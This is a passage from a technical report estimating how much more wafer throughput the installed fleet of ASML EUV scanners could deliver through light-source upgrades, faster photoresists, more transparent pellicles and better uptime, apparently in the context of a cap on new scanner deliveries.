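| NXE:4200H | 2032–33 | at least 330 |
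| NXE:4600 | about 2031 or later | at least 400 |

The roadmap is probably the better guide, because it gives a throughput for each model and ASML expects a commercial 1,000-watt source to take "some time". A delivery cap would block these models but not necessarily the new source. ASML might be able to fit the source to existing scanners, but it told heise online that it could not yet confirm this.

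### What has to change along with the source

A scanner that exposes 330 wafers per hour spends 10.9 seconds on each. Doubling the power from 500 to 1,000 watts would cut exposure at 30 mJ/cm² to 4.2 seconds, so reaching that rate would also require cutting the overhead from about 8 seconds to 6.7, even though the mask would sweep twice as fast. ASML told heise online that the scanner would have to move masks faster and withstand the higher power permanently. Van Gerven reports that throughput should eventually reach 400 to 500 wafers per hour, or 7.2 to 9 seconds per wafer. The overhead alone takes about that long today, so most of the further gain at ordinary doses would have to come from the stages and wafer handling.

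More droplets also produce more debris. If droplets stay 27 µm across, a source running all day uses about 370 grams of tin at today's rate and would use about 620 grams at 100,000 droplets per second. The chamber has to catch or pump away all of it before it settles on the collector. Droplets also have to be spaced apart, because the plasma from one pushes on the next and deforms it. By 2019 ASML had achieved a spacing of 1.5 mm at 80,000 droplets per second, which implies a droplet speed of 120 metres per second. Keeping that spacing at 100,000 droplets per second would require a speed of 150 metres per second.

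If 0.6% of the light still reaches the wafer, a 1,000-watt source delivers about 6 watts there, and most of the rest heats the mirrors, the mask and other parts in the scanner. Warm mirrors change shape and blur the image, and the 3800E already has adjustable optics to correct for this. In *Sub-10 nm EUV Lithography at 1000 W power*, ASML's Mark van de Kerkhof also expects more unwanted plasma inside the scanner and a need for stricter control of particles on masks and wafers. He adds in *Present and Future of EUV lithography* (2025) that stray light at other wavelengths lowers image contrast.

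The pellicle is especially vulnerable because it is a very thin film directly in the beam. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's current silicon-based pellicle transmits over 90% of the light and works with sources of 380 watts. Carbon-nanotube films can transmit up to 97% and survive more than 1,500 °C, which makes them the main candidate for sources of 600 to 1,000 watts. A fab without a suitable pellicle would have to run its source below full power on the layers that need one, or print those layers without protection and risk defects.

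### Finer features use up some of the gain

Van de Kerkhof gives two reasons for raising source power: faster scanners, and resists that need higher doses for smaller features. Smaller features need higher doses because photons arrive at random, and the percentage variation is larger where fewer of them land. A photon at 13.5 nm carries so much energy that a dose of 30 mJ/cm² delivers only about 20 photons per square nanometre. A square 13 nm wide, the smallest feature size of a Low-NA scanner, receives about 3,400 photons, with a typical variation of 1.7%. A square 8 nm wide receives about 1,300, with a variation of 2.8%. The resist absorbs only some of these photons, so the real variation is larger and can leave lines rough, broken or joined together.

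Giving the 8 nm square as many photons as the larger one would take 79 mJ/cm². Fabs can avoid some of that increase with better resists, but Vineet Vijayakrishnan Nair of the memory maker Micron writes in EUV Litho's collection that DRAM production already runs close to the limits set by random variation.

In ASML's ratings, a higher exposure dose offsets part of the throughput gain from a more powerful source. The 2018 source supplied 250 watts for a rated dose of 20 mJ/cm², or 12.5 watts per mJ/cm². A 500-watt source has twice the power, but at today's rated dose of 30 mJ/cm² it supplies 16.7 watts per mJ/cm², only a third more.

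Higher doses could also offset some or all of the gain from the next doubling of source power. At a constant dose of 60 mJ/cm² and 8 seconds of overhead per wafer, going from 500 to 1,000 watts raises a 3800E's throughput from 146 to 220 wafers per hour, a gain of 51%. If the dose rises to 90 mJ/cm² at the same time, throughput reaches only 175 wafers per hour, a gain of 20%, and at 120 mJ/cm² there is no gain.

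A scanner that keeps its old light source processes fewer wafers per hour as doses rise. The same 3800E would drop 25%, from 146 to 109 wafers per hour, if it were moved from layers at 60 mJ/cm² to layers at 90 mJ/cm². It would need a 750-watt source to return to 146 wafers per hour.

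## Productivity upgrades for scanners already installed

Owners can upgrade a scanner's light source and increase its speed after installation. ASML sells these upgrades, and in 2026 this business grew faster than the company had expected.

### What an upgrade consists of

A hardware upgrade replaces one of the scanner's modules. The best candidates are the light source's collector, drive laser (the CO₂ laser that fires at the tin) and droplet generator. ASML has improved all three over the years. According to Maas and colleagues, the 3600D had a more powerful drive laser and better control of the plasma, and the 3800E added still more laser power, more droplets per second and a new system for managing tin.

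In late 2022, ASML reportedly tested a 3600D at 185 wafers per hour instead of 160, using a collector mirror that reflects more light. If the machine's overhead stayed at 10 seconds per wafer, the higher speed required about 30% more light. That is a lot to expect from one mirror, so the test machine's light source probably had other improvements too.

Software upgrades get more output from a scanner's existing parts. They could, for example, let the stages move closer to their mechanical limits, or reduce the light that the source holds in reserve to keep the dose steady. ASML (2026) explained in July that much of its upgrade business is led by software, so an upgrade takes little machine time and the customer gets the extra productivity at once. In its opening remarks on that month's investor call, ASML (2026) attributed its higher gross margin mainly to very profitable parts of the installed-base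 business, which fits that account because software costs almost nothing to copy.

Chipmakers buy upgrades because they have run out of room. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told analysts in July that customers want more capacity from their existing fabs as quickly as possible. He also said that the upgrades cover every version of the Low-NA EUV scanner and that ASML plans new upgrades for 2027 and 2028, according to Statementdog's transcript of the call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). New scanners are mostly used for the 2 nm node and later for 1.4 nm, while many of the upgrades go to machines that print earlier nodes, such as 3 nm.

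### The packages, model by model

The 2023 roadmap from Maas and colleagues shows three productivity enhancement packages, at 137, 145 and 160 wafers per hour. The 137 package is most likely for the 3400B and the other two for the 3400C, given that the base ratings are 112 wafers per hour for the 3400B, 135 for the 3400C and 160 for the 3600D.

The sizes of the gains support this. A 3600D already exposes 160 wafers per hour, so none of the three packages would speed it up. The 137 package would add 22% to a 3400B but only 1.5% to a 3400C, which is hardly worth selling. A 3400C would gain 7% from the 145 package and 18.5% from the 160 package. The match for the 145 package is the least certain, because it could also be a second upgrade for the 3400B.

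Each upgrade package appears to bring a scanner up to the level of the model that replaced it. An upgraded 3400B exposes 137 wafers per hour, compared with 135 for a new 3400C, and an upgraded 3400C exposes 160, the same as a new 3600D.

The older figure of 145 wafers per hour for the 3400B is almost certainly a rating at a dose of 20 mJ/cm². CDRinfo reported that ASML planned a package for mid-2019 that would bring the 3400B to that rate. *Inside EUV*, from January 2019, also gives 145 for the 3400B and compares it with 170 for the coming 3400C, which is the 3400C's rating at 20 mJ/cm². With an overhead of 10 seconds per wafer, a scanner that exposes 145 wafers per hour at 20 mJ/cm² exposes 112 at 30 mJ/cm².

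That equals the base rating on the 2023 roadmap, so the 112 figure probably describes a 3400B at 30 mJ/cm² that already has its 2019 package. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400B* gives the original target as 125 wafers per hour, or about 94 at 30 mJ/cm² by the same method. If this is right, upgrades have raised the oldest production model from 94 to 137 wafers per hour, about 45%, on the same frame.

The 3800E has the best-documented upgrade history. The first machines shipped with a rating of 195 wafers per hour and a promised upgrade to 220, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond*. The stages could handle 220 from the start, but the first light source was too weak. ASML says its engineers had upgraded most of the early machines to full specification in customers' fabs by mid-2025. In January 2026 ASML said it had demonstrated 230 wafers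 per hour at some customers, and in April it gave 230 as the model's new throughput (ASML, 2026).

The table below lists these steps. Its last column shows the gain each would bring at a dose of 60 mJ/cm² if the whole gain came from more light and overhead were 8 seconds for the 3800E and 10 seconds for the others.

| Model | Before (wafers per hour) | After (wafers per hour) | Gain at 30 mJ/cm² | Gain at 60 mJ/cm² |
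|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 112 | 137 | 22% | 28% |
| NXE:3400C | 135 | 160 | 19% | 24% |
| NXE:3600D | 160 | 185 (ASML test) | 16% | 21% |
| NXE:3800E | 195 | 230 | 18% | 24% |

The percentage gain in throughput from more light grows with the dose, but the gain from shorter overhead shrinks. If ASML raised the 3800E from 220 to 230 wafers per hour by cutting handling time by 0.7 seconds per wafer, the gain would be 4.5% at 30 mJ/cm² but only 3% at 60 mJ/cm².

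The 2023 roadmap also includes an upgrade package for the High-NA EXE:5000 that raises its throughput from 150 to 190 wafers per hour and improves its overlay. This adds little to total capacity for now because so few High-NA machines are in use.

### How much of the gain is still to come

The estimated fleet at the end of 2025 has an average rating of 166 wafers per hour, counting the older models at their base ratings and the 3800E at 220. If every scanner reached the highest rate the table lists for its model, the average would rise 12 to 13%, to 187. At a dose of 60 mJ/cm², the average would rise 16%, from 107 to 124.

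Owners probably already have part of this gain, because the upgrade packages for the 3400B and 3400C are several years old and chipmakers have been short of capacity. If all the 3400Bs and 3400Cs have been upgraded, the remaining gain is only 7 to 8% at the rated dose. More than three-quarters of that would come from bringing 3600Ds to 185 wafers per hour, because they are the most numerous model.

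In July, a Morgan Stanley analyst asked ASML how large the remaining upgrade opportunity was, given how customers' machines were configured at the time. Fouquet described strong demand and said more products were coming but gave no figure, so any number for the fleet's unused potential remains an estimate.

ASML also shipped quite a few of its slower 3600Ds in the first half of 2026, Dassen said, according to Statementdog's transcript. He expected ASML to ship 30% more machines in 2027 than in 2026, with about 45% more wafer capacity in total, so the average machine shipped in 2027 should be 11 to 12% faster than the average one shipped in 2026. That difference would fit with 3600Ds making up about a quarter of 2026 shipments. These 3600Ds have more room for upgrades than new 3800Es.

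### What the sales figures show

ASML reports upgrades and service together, as installed-base sales. This line covers all its products, including DUV scanners.

| Quarter of 2026 | ASML's forecast (€ billion) | Result (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Second | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Third | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Fourth | 3.7 | not yet reported |

Including the fourth-quarter forecast, the year's total is €12.3 billion, 50% more than the €8.2 billion in 2025. In July, ASML had expected growth of just over 30%. According to trend's *Chip-Ausrüster ASML mit Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026), Fouquet said the modernization of installed machines had been surprisingly strong.

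Upgrades made up only part of the third quarter's €3.3 billion. Much of the rest was service, which grows almost automatically because every new EUV scanner needs maintenance. Dassen named upgrades as the main reason sales came in €400 million above the forecast, and as the main driver of the increase he expected in the fourth quarter.

The growth of the fleet gives a rough lower limit for upgrade revenue. The number of EUV scanners is growing by about a fifth in 2026. If all €8.2 billion in 2025 had been service revenue, and it grew at the same rate, it would reach €9.8 billion in 2026, leaving about €2.5 billion for upgrades. The true figure is probably higher, since ASML already reported good demand for upgrades in 2025. It would be lower only if service revenue grew much faster than the fleet, for example because ASML raised its prices.

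Estimating how many extra wafers that money bought is much harder, because some of it went to DUV scanners and some upgrades improve overlay or image quality instead of speed. Scanner prices are a partial guide. Dassen told analysts that the price of ASML's scanners has historically risen in step with throughput, so customers in effect paid for speed and got better overlay and imaging for free. A new scanner that exposes 230 wafers per hour and sells for about €300 million costs about €1.3 million for each wafer per hour of throughput.

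If upgrades cost the same and all went to EUV scanners, €2.5 billion would buy about 1,900 wafers per hour, less than 4% of the fleet's total rating. At a quarter of that cost, it would buy 14%. Either result is consistent with the reported revenue. Future sales will be even harder to interpret because ASML has finished negotiating higher prices with its main customers and expects the full effect from 2028, so revenue could then rise without any extra wafers.

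### What an older frame cannot take

None of the known packages brings a 3600D to the 220 wafers per hour of a 3800E. The newer model has faster wafer stages, a faster wafer handler and a mask stage that accelerates harder. Van Gerven reports in *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* that ASML originally developed the wafer stages for High-NA scanners. Fitting them to an older machine would be a much bigger job than replacing a collector, because the frame, motors and cooling would have to cope with the larger forces.

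The optics are another obstacle, because a 3600D lacks the adjustable optics that the 3800E uses to correct for warm mirrors. An owner who put a much stronger source on a 3600D might therefore have to run the source below full power to keep the image sharp. The 3600D's optics also appear to be specific to the model, since Dassen said in July that ASML would stop building 3600Ds around the end of 2026 because it would run out of one component, apparently the projection optics from Zeiss.

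The gap between the 3800E and its successor, the 3800F, looks smaller. ASML's 2023 roadmap had the NXE:4000F, at 250 wafers per hour, in the 3800F's place. In April 2026 ASML raised the 3800F's specification from 250 to 260 wafers per hour. The 3800F will ship in small numbers in 2027 and contribute more to capacity from 2028. Chipmakers will be able to use the two models side by side on the same products, and an analyst on the July call described their base systems as very similar.

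That analyst asked how customers choose between upgrading a 3800E and buying a 3800F. Fouquet replied that they want as many of both as possible. He did not say that a 3800E can become a 3800F, and the mechanics suggest that the conversion would take more than a brighter source. At the mask-stage acceleration that Patel recalled, exposure and reversals together take a 3800E at least 10.5 seconds per wafer. Everything else takes another 4.7 seconds, which limits the machine to about 237 wafers per hour even with unlimited light. Reaching 260 wafers per hour would require faster stages or quicker handling, unless Patel's figure is too low.

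### Whether the 1,000-watt source can be retrofitted

ASML told heise online that it could not yet confirm whether installed scanners can be retrofitted with the new light source, and its other statements don't resolve the question. In April 2026 it said that the source secures the future of Low-NA scanners for many years and would allow 330 wafers per hour in 2031. That forecast is for ASML's product roadmap, where new models carry the new source, and it doesn't show what an older scanner could use.

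Some form of retrofit seems possible. ASML designs its Low-NA and High-NA scanners to share as many modules as they can, which makes a source that fits more than one model more likely. The 3800E's source power has also risen from about 400 to 500 watts since its launch. But the extra tin and heat from a 1,000-watt source would probably also require changes to the cooling and to the vessel that contains the plasma. ASML might offer a lower-power version for older machines, which would still make them more productive at high doses.

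### A ceiling for each generation

The highest rate ASML has shown or sold for a model is a cautious estimate of what its frame can do. A generous estimate is the rate the next model reaches with its own improvements, assuming ASML finds a way to fit most of them to the older machine. The table gives both estimates at 30 mJ/cm².

| Model | Estimated number, end of 2025 | Cautious ceiling (wafers per hour) | Generous ceiling (wafers per hour) |
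|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 40 | 137 | 160 |
| NXE:3400C | 60 | 160 | 185 |
| NXE:3600D | 130 | 185 | 220 |
| NXE:3800E | 90 | 230 | 260 |
| Fleet average | 320 in total | 187 | 217 |

The generous ceilings amount to a 31% gain over the starting average of 166. The cautious gain of 12 to 13% requires only technology that ASML has already demonstrated. The generous gain depends on fitting new stages to 130 model 3600D machines, which is the least likely part of that estimate.

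At the doses that fabs probably use, the possible gain is larger, because today's light sources are too dim to run the stages near their top speed. A 3600D exposes about 103 wafers per hour at 60 mJ/cm², but its stages have already handled 185 at a lower dose, so with enough light it could expose 185 at 60 mJ/cm² too. If every scanner in the fleet reached the cautious estimate of its ceiling at 60 mJ/cm², the average would rise by 75%, from 107 to 187 wafers per hour.

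That would take sources of about 500 watts on the 3400B, 660 on the 3400C, 870 on the 3600D and 1,080 on the 3800E, assuming that 0.6% of the light still reaches the wafer. The 75% figure is an upper limit for brighter sources on unchanged stages, and heat in the older optics would probably keep the fleet below it. Much of the potential gain depends on whether ASML can retrofit its new sources, because the known packages add only 16% at this dose, less than a quarter of that limit.

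### Production lost during installation

A scanner can't expose wafers while engineers replace its parts. At Patel's 75 wafers per hour and 90% availability, a scanner makes 1,620 passes a day. ASML gives no standard installation times, but if a hardware upgrade takes the scanner out of production for ten days, the owner loses 16,200 passes. If the upgrade makes the scanner 22% faster, the extra output will make up for the loss in about 45 days.

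Smaller gains justify less downtime. If a 4.5% improvement took ten days to install, the scanner would need more than seven months to make up for the lost passes. If a software upgrade delivered the same gain with half a day of downtime, it would need only 11 days. This is one reason software-led upgrades suit owners who are short of capacity. Owners can also schedule hardware work during maintenance that would stop the machine anyway.

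Downtime for upgrades would reduce the fleet's output only slightly. If every scanner were down for ten days in the same year, that year's output would fall by 2.7%, and owners would spread the work over several years. The analyst who asked about the 3800F suggested that chipmakers would rather buy a new machine than stop a busy production line. A delivery cap would remove that option, giving them more reason to accept the downtime.

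A cap on new scanners could also speed up the supply of upgrade parts. ASML planned to build about 85 Low-NA scanners in 2027, each with its own light source. If it could not deliver the scanners, it could offer their light sources to owners of existing machines, as long as the parts were compatible. The teams that install new scanners would be free to install them. At 85 a year, ASML could replace the light source in every machine in a fleet of about 390 in four to five years.

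## Faster photoresists and more transparent pellicles

Chipmakers can also speed up a scanner by using a more sensitive photoresist, which needs less light to print each wafer. A more transparent pellicle, the thin film that protects the mask, helps by letting more of the source's light reach the wafer. Both changes work on scanners of any age, but printing defects limit how far a fab can take them.

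### How a resist turns photons into a pattern

An EUV photon carries 92 electronvolts of energy, many times what it takes to break a chemical bond. When the resist absorbs one, an atom ejects an electron almost at once. As *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography* (2026) explains, this sets off a shower of slower electrons within femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). The slower electrons drive much of the chemistry, but they also blur the image by spreading out from where the photon landed.

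The bake completes the reactions, which change how easily the resist dissolves. The developer then removes either the exposed or the unexposed parts, and the remaining resist shields the film underneath during etching.

Most EUV resists in use are chemically amplified. They contain molecules that release acid after exposure, and during the bake each acid molecule triggers many reactions in the surrounding polymer. This lets the resist respond to very few photons, but the acid also drifts during the bake. Takahiro Kozawa of Osaka University writes in EUV Litho's collection that this drift limits how fine a pattern the resists can hold.

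### Why fabs can't simply use a more sensitive resist

The main obstacle is that photons arrive at random. The table uses the example of a contact, a hole that the fab later fills with metal to connect two layers. It assumes that the hole is a square 13 nm wide, that the resist absorbs 20% of the light, and that the hole fails to open if the resist there absorbs at least 20% fewer photons than average.

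| | 30 mJ/cm² | 60 mJ/cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Photons that reach the hole | 3,400 | 6,900 |
| Photons that the resist absorbs | 690 | 1,380 |
| Typical variation between holes | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| Holes that fail | about 30 per billion | about 1 per 100 trillion |

A large processor has billions of contacts, so at 30 failures per billion every chip would have defects. Doubling the dose almost eliminates the failures, but lowering it even slightly to save light causes many more. If a new resist needed only 27 mJ/cm² instead of 30 but still absorbed 20% of the light, about 150 contacts per billion would fail, nearly five times as many.

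The 20% failure threshold is only an illustration, and real resists add their own randomness because their molecules are unevenly mixed. This randomness can roughen lines and leave scattered features missing from a large array, as *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films* (2024) describes. Allen Gabor of IBM argues in EUV Litho's collection that roughness and failures need separate measures, because a pattern can print completely and still be too rough. He also expects random variation, rather than optical resolution, to become the main limit on manufacturing.

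Engineers describe the problem as a trade-off between resolution, roughness and sensitivity. More blur smooths rough edges but costs resolution, while a higher dose reduces roughness but costs scanner time. A common rule of thumb is

resolution³ × roughness² × dose = constant

where resolution is the size of the smallest feature and the constant depends on the resist. A lower constant means a better resist. With the same resist and feature size, halving the dose makes edges about 41% rougher. The trade-off was first identified in DUV resists and may work somewhat differently with EUV, so the formula is only a rough guide.

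### Metal-oxide and dry resists

A resist can avoid part of this trade-off by absorbing more of the light, which metal-oxide resists do with tin. Dorney, Pollentier and colleagues describe these resists in *Fundamental Understanding of Exposure and Process Chemistry for Enhanced Lithography and Stability* (2025) as small clusters of tin and oxygen with organic groups attached. Exposure removes some of these groups and leaves reactive sites on the tin atoms. During the bake, the sites link into a dense network, which stays on the wafer when the developer removes the rest.

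Tin-oxide resists absorb EUV light about five times as well as chemically amplified ones and withstand etching 10 to 100 times better, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production*. The absorption figure comes from Inpria, a JSR subsidiary that makes these resists. Better etch resistance allows thinner films, but thinner films absorb less light, which offsets part of the gain. If a chemically amplified film 40 nm thick absorbs 20% of the light, a tin-oxide film half as thick absorbs about 43%, so it could absorb the same number of photons at slightly less than half the dose.

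The main difficulty with metal-oxide resists is their sensitivity to air. Dorney and colleagues at the Belgian research centre imec report that line widths change with the surrounding atmosphere and with how long a coated wafer waits between steps. They say this is why chipmakers had made little use of these resists in volume manufacturing by 2025.

Liquid developers can also pull thin lines over and leave metal residue behind. Jiwon Kim and colleagues at Hanyang University report in EUV Litho's collection that they instead used a chlorine and argon plasma to develop a metal-oxide resist. Lines and pillars of 10 to 50 nm stayed upright, with an edge roughness of about 3 nm. When the team etched the patterns into silicon dioxide, the liquid-developed samples had defects where metal residue had blocked the etch. Plasma development suppressed these defects.

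Lam Research, an American maker of chip equipment, sells a fully dry process called Aether. Its machines deposit the resist from vapour and develop it with gas.

| Resist | How it works | Main drawback | Use in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemically amplified | Acid multiplies the effect of each photon | Acid drift blurs fine features | Most EUV layers |
| Metal-oxide, applied as a liquid | Tin clusters link into a network | Sensitive to air and delays | Planned for some DRAM layers |
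| Dry-deposited | Similar metal chemistry, applied as vapour | Needs new coating and developing machines | In volume production, with DRAM as the first announced use |

Chipmakers have been slow to adopt metal-oxide resists. Patel and Koch (2025) judged in *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share* that these resists offered too little benefit for chipmakers to switch on existing nodes. They expected High-NA to change this because its shallow depth of focus requires very thin films. Lapedus finds in *The Latest News In Lithography* that chipmakers still tend to use chemically amplified resists.

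Memory makers are adopting faster resists first. JSR's metal-oxide resist plant in South Korea should start up by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce, and Samsung and SK hynix reportedly plan to use its resist on selected layers of their next DRAM generation. Semiconductor Digest reported that Lam announced in January 2025 that a memory manufacturer would use Aether for its most advanced DRAM. By 2026 Lam described the process as part of high-volume manufacturing. DRAM matters for AI output because it accounts for about 40% of the EUV passes in Patel's estimate.

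Logic will probably take longer. Imec has qualified Lam's resist for wiring with a 28 nm pitch (the distance from one line to the next) at the 2 nm node and beyond, according to TechPowerUp's *Lam Research Establishes 28nm Pitch in High-Resolution Patterning Through Dry Photoresist Technology*. Inpria has reported patterns at an 18 nm pitch. But Tom's Hardware expects the High-NA logic processes that IBM and Lam are developing to reach volume production no earlier than the early 2030s.

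### Cutting the dose after exposure

Some treatments lower the dose that an existing resist needs. Researchers at imec built BEFORCE, a machine that combines an EUV source with a bake chamber and instruments for tracking the chemistry. They exposed metal-oxide films and baked them in different gas mixtures. They measured sensitivity as the dose at which half of the film's thickness remains after development.

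Ivan Pollentier of imec told All About Industries that raising the oxygen in the bake from 21%, the level in air, to 50% made the resist 15 to 20% more sensitive, which corresponds to a 13 to 17% lower dose (*Imec Increases EUV Lithography Throughput With Oxygen Injection*). *Unraveling Dose Reduction in Metal Oxide Resists via Post-Exposure Bake Environment* (Nenni, 2026) gives a larger reduction of 25 to 30%. At least some of the difference seems to come from the starting point, because one of Nenni's comparisons begins with no oxygen. Pollentier's figure is more relevant to a fab that now bakes in air.

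The team also tested whether air mattered more during the bake or during the wait before it. They kept some films in air and baked them in vacuum, and did the reverse with others. The atmosphere during the bake had the larger effect. However, most of these results come from a model resist, and Nenni reports that commercial resists responded less strongly to oxygen.

If the dose fell by 13 to 17% from 60 mJ/cm², a 3800E's throughput would rise from 146 wafers per hour to about 160–165. But oxygen in the bake can't increase the number of photons the resist absorbed during exposure. At a 15% lower dose, the relative random variation in the photon count rises by about 8%, and the half-thickness measure doesn't show how many contacts would fail as a result. A resist that absorbs a larger share of the photons avoids this problem.

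Dorney and colleagues also changed the dose a tin-oxide resist needs by changing only the small negative ions accompanying its clusters. They exposed three versions of the resist at 77 doses between 0 and 170 mJ/cm² on an NXE:3400B. The required doses differed significantly, although all three versions lost similar amounts of their organic groups at 35 mJ/cm². The difference therefore probably arises after exposure, which gives chemists something to adjust besides absorption.

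Heat does not help every resist. *A High-Resolution EUV Zinc-Oximate Resist* (Chen, Holzmeier and colleagues, 2026) tested a zinc-based material that prints very fine patterns. Baking the material after exposure broke bonds in both exposed and unexposed areas, which reduced the contrast between them.

The largest reported dose reduction comes from repairing the pattern after printing. In directed self-assembly, the fab turns a rough EUV pattern into a chemical guide and coats it with molecules whose two halves repel each other. The molecules form regular stripes along the guide and smooth out its errors. Kyunghyeon Lee of the University of Chicago writes in EUV Litho's collection that imec and Intel achieved line roughness below 2 nm this way with a 50% lower dose. On a 3800E, cutting the dose from 60 to 30 mJ/cm² would raise throughput by half. The method works best for regular patterns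 and needs extra coating, baking and etching steps, but no extra EUV passes.

Fabs can also reduce the light a resist needs by adding an underlayer, a thin film beneath the resist that can improve adhesion and supply extra electrons. Lam's dry process includes such films. New absorber materials on the mask form a sharper image than the usual tantalum compounds, and Ayumi Moriya of the mask-materials company HOYA expects them to lower the required dose as well.

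### Pellicles and the light they absorb

A pellicle sits a few millimetres above the mask, so any particle that lands on it is too far out of focus to print. Because the light crosses the pellicle twice, the fraction of light that gets through is the square of the pellicle's transmission. The table shows the effect on a 3800E at a dose of 60 mJ/cm², with the 8 seconds of overhead assumed earlier.

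| Pellicle transmission, one pass | Light left after two passes | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No pellicle | 100% | 146 |
| 97% | 94% | 140 |
| 94% | 88% | 134 |
| 90% | 81% | 126 |
| 88% | 77% | 122 |

Replacing a pellicle that transmits 90% of EUV light with one that transmits 97% raises throughput by 11%. Canatu, a Finnish maker of carbon-nanotube membranes, claims gains of up to 7–15% in *EUV pellicles*. The upper end would require a higher dose or an original pellicle that transmits less than 90%.

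Pellicles have become more transparent. ASML's early silicon films let through 83% of EUV light, and AnandTech's *EUV Pellicles Ready For Fabs, Expected to Boost Chip Yields and Sizes* reported 88% for the version on sale in 2021. A metal-silicide prototype had reached 90.6% and withstood a 400-watt source, which heated it to 600 °C. The target in the 2023 roadmap from Maas and colleagues is more than 94%.

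Carbon-nanotube films have already met that target in tests. Timmermans, Brems and Gallagher (2024) report transmission above 95% for imec's version. A version from imec and Mitsui Chemicals transmits more than 94% and can withstand over 1,000 watts, according to Optics & Photonics News.

The film has to last as well as withstand the heat. EUV light makes the scanner's protective hydrogen reactive enough to eat away carbon. Chen's *Mask Contamination* cites tests by the Korean supplier S&S Tech in which a metal-silicide pellicle's transmission fell from 92% to 90% after four hours at 400 watts, and the pellicle broke after five. A coated nanotube pellicle lasted 13 hours.

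If those are hours of exposure to EUV light, 13 hours is enough for about 5,600 wafers on a 3800E at 30 mJ/cm², or 2,800 at 60. *CNT Pellicles Explained*, a post on the investor's blog silentvalue, cites a similar figure of about 5,000 passes from an ASML-related paper of late 2025. *High-transparency pellicles for high-power EUV lithography* (Lima, Ueda and colleagues, 2022) gives the required lifetime as 10,000 wafers or more. At Patel's throughput and availability, a pellicle that lasted 5,000 passes would need replacing after about three days of continuous use.

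Pellicle supply could therefore slow adoption. The fleet of about 320 scanners makes roughly 190 million passes a year on Patel's assumptions. If half of those passes used pellicles that lasted 5,000 passes each, fabs would need about 19,000 pellicles a year. A more sensitive resist would reduce that number, because each pass would expose the pellicle to less light.

Chen concludes that pellicles are still far from adequate for volume production, but TSMC's experience suggests a less pessimistic view. Bits&Chips reported that the company originally left them off to save light but later developed its own. In 2024, TSMC said that these lasted four times as long as before and caused 80 times fewer defects. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC intends to convert an older fab to make them.

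### The risk of running without a pellicle

Running a 3800E without a pellicle, rather than with one that has 90% transmission, would raise its throughput by 16% at 60 mJ/cm². But any particle that landed on the mask would then print in every field of every wafer until someone found it. Chen lists rates ranging from one new particle a day (an old SK hynix report) to one per 20,000 wafers (a recent Micron assumption). ASML's target was one per 10,000 wafers.

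Suppose a particle lands on each mask once every 10,000 wafers and the fab inspects one wafer in every 100. On average, the fab would expose 50 wafers before finding the particle, or 0.5% of production for each mask. A logic wafer with 20 EUV layers uses at least 20 masks, so nearly 10% of wafers would have a defect on at least one layer. At Micron's rate, about 5% would.

For a large AI processor that fills the whole field, one badly placed particle ruins every die on the wafer. DRAM is safer because it has fewer EUV layers and many small dies in each field, so a particle usually spoils only one of them. These figures are upper limits because some particles land where they do no harm, and the fab can strip and re-expose wafers it hasn't etched yet. Each re-exposed wafer needs another EUV pass, however. For large dies, the loss could still cancel much of the gain in speed.

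Bare masks also need regular cleaning, which wears them out. Chen estimates that a mask cleaned every two weeks would need replacing about twice a year if it can be cleaned only ten times. Micron found that even one clean changed the shape of the newer absorber materials, so a fab that adopts them to reduce the exposure dose may have to replace masks sooner.

### How much of the saving becomes throughput

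At 60 mJ/cm², exposure takes up about two-thirds of the time a 3800E spends on each wafer, and a larger share on older models. If every layer needed 20% less dose, the fleet's average throughput would rise by about a sixth, from 107 to 124 wafers per hour. Fitting every scanner with its best known upgrade would raise it by about the same amount.

Finer features on a new node would offset much of this gain. By the rule of thumb, printing features 7% smaller at the same roughness takes about 25% more dose, which cancels a 20% dose reduction. Fabs could also keep the old dose and get fewer defects instead of higher speed, which may be the better choice for large processors.

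There is more room for these gains at an existing node because its features no longer shrink. TSMC has credited changes in dose and resist for higher output per scanner, so fabs do use some of these savings to make more wafers. They still have to adjust and test each layer again, but that effort would be more worthwhile if deliveries of new scanners were capped.

Faster photoresists could plausibly lower the dose by 10 to 20% on half of all passes, which would raise the existing fleet's output by 4 to 8%. If half of all passes also switched from pellicles with 90% transmission to ones with 97%, output would rise by another 5 to 6%. Together, the two changes would add roughly 9 to 14%, provided that yields hold and the new pellicles last long enough.

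The resist changes need no action by ASML. The fab applies and develops the resist in machines made by other companies, and JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu make nearly 85% of the world's EUV resist. ASML is slightly more involved with pellicles. Mitsui and other suppliers make them, but ASML certifies new films for use in its scanners.

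## Scanner uptime and hours of use

A scanner adds nothing to output while it is broken, under maintenance or waiting for wafers. Chipmakers that can't add scanners could make more wafers by reducing the time lost this way, without changing the machines or the resist.

### How a scanner spends its year

SEMI's E10 standard divides a machine's time into six states that don't overlap. The table shows what each state means for a scanner and how two hypothetical scanners might spend the 8,760 hours in a year.

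| State | What the scanner is doing | Scanner A (hours) | Scanner B (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Exposing wafers for sale | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Standby | Ready, but without wafers | 500 | 100 |
| Engineering | Running experiments | 400 | 100 |
| Scheduled downtime | Planned maintenance or upgrades | 500 | 800 |
| Unscheduled downtime | Broken or under repair | 360 | 760 |
| Nonscheduled time | Fab closed, or staff training | 0 | 0 |

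Scanner A matches the earlier example, with 90.2% availability and 88.6% utilization. Scanner B is available for only 82.2% of the year, but its utilization is 97.2%, so the two make the same number of wafers. To make more, scanner A needs a steadier supply of wafers, while scanner B needs fewer and shorter stops.

Engineering time is easily confused with downtime. Robinson recommends counting time as downtime whenever production could not have used the machine, even if engineers were working on it.

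### From 40% availability to about 90%

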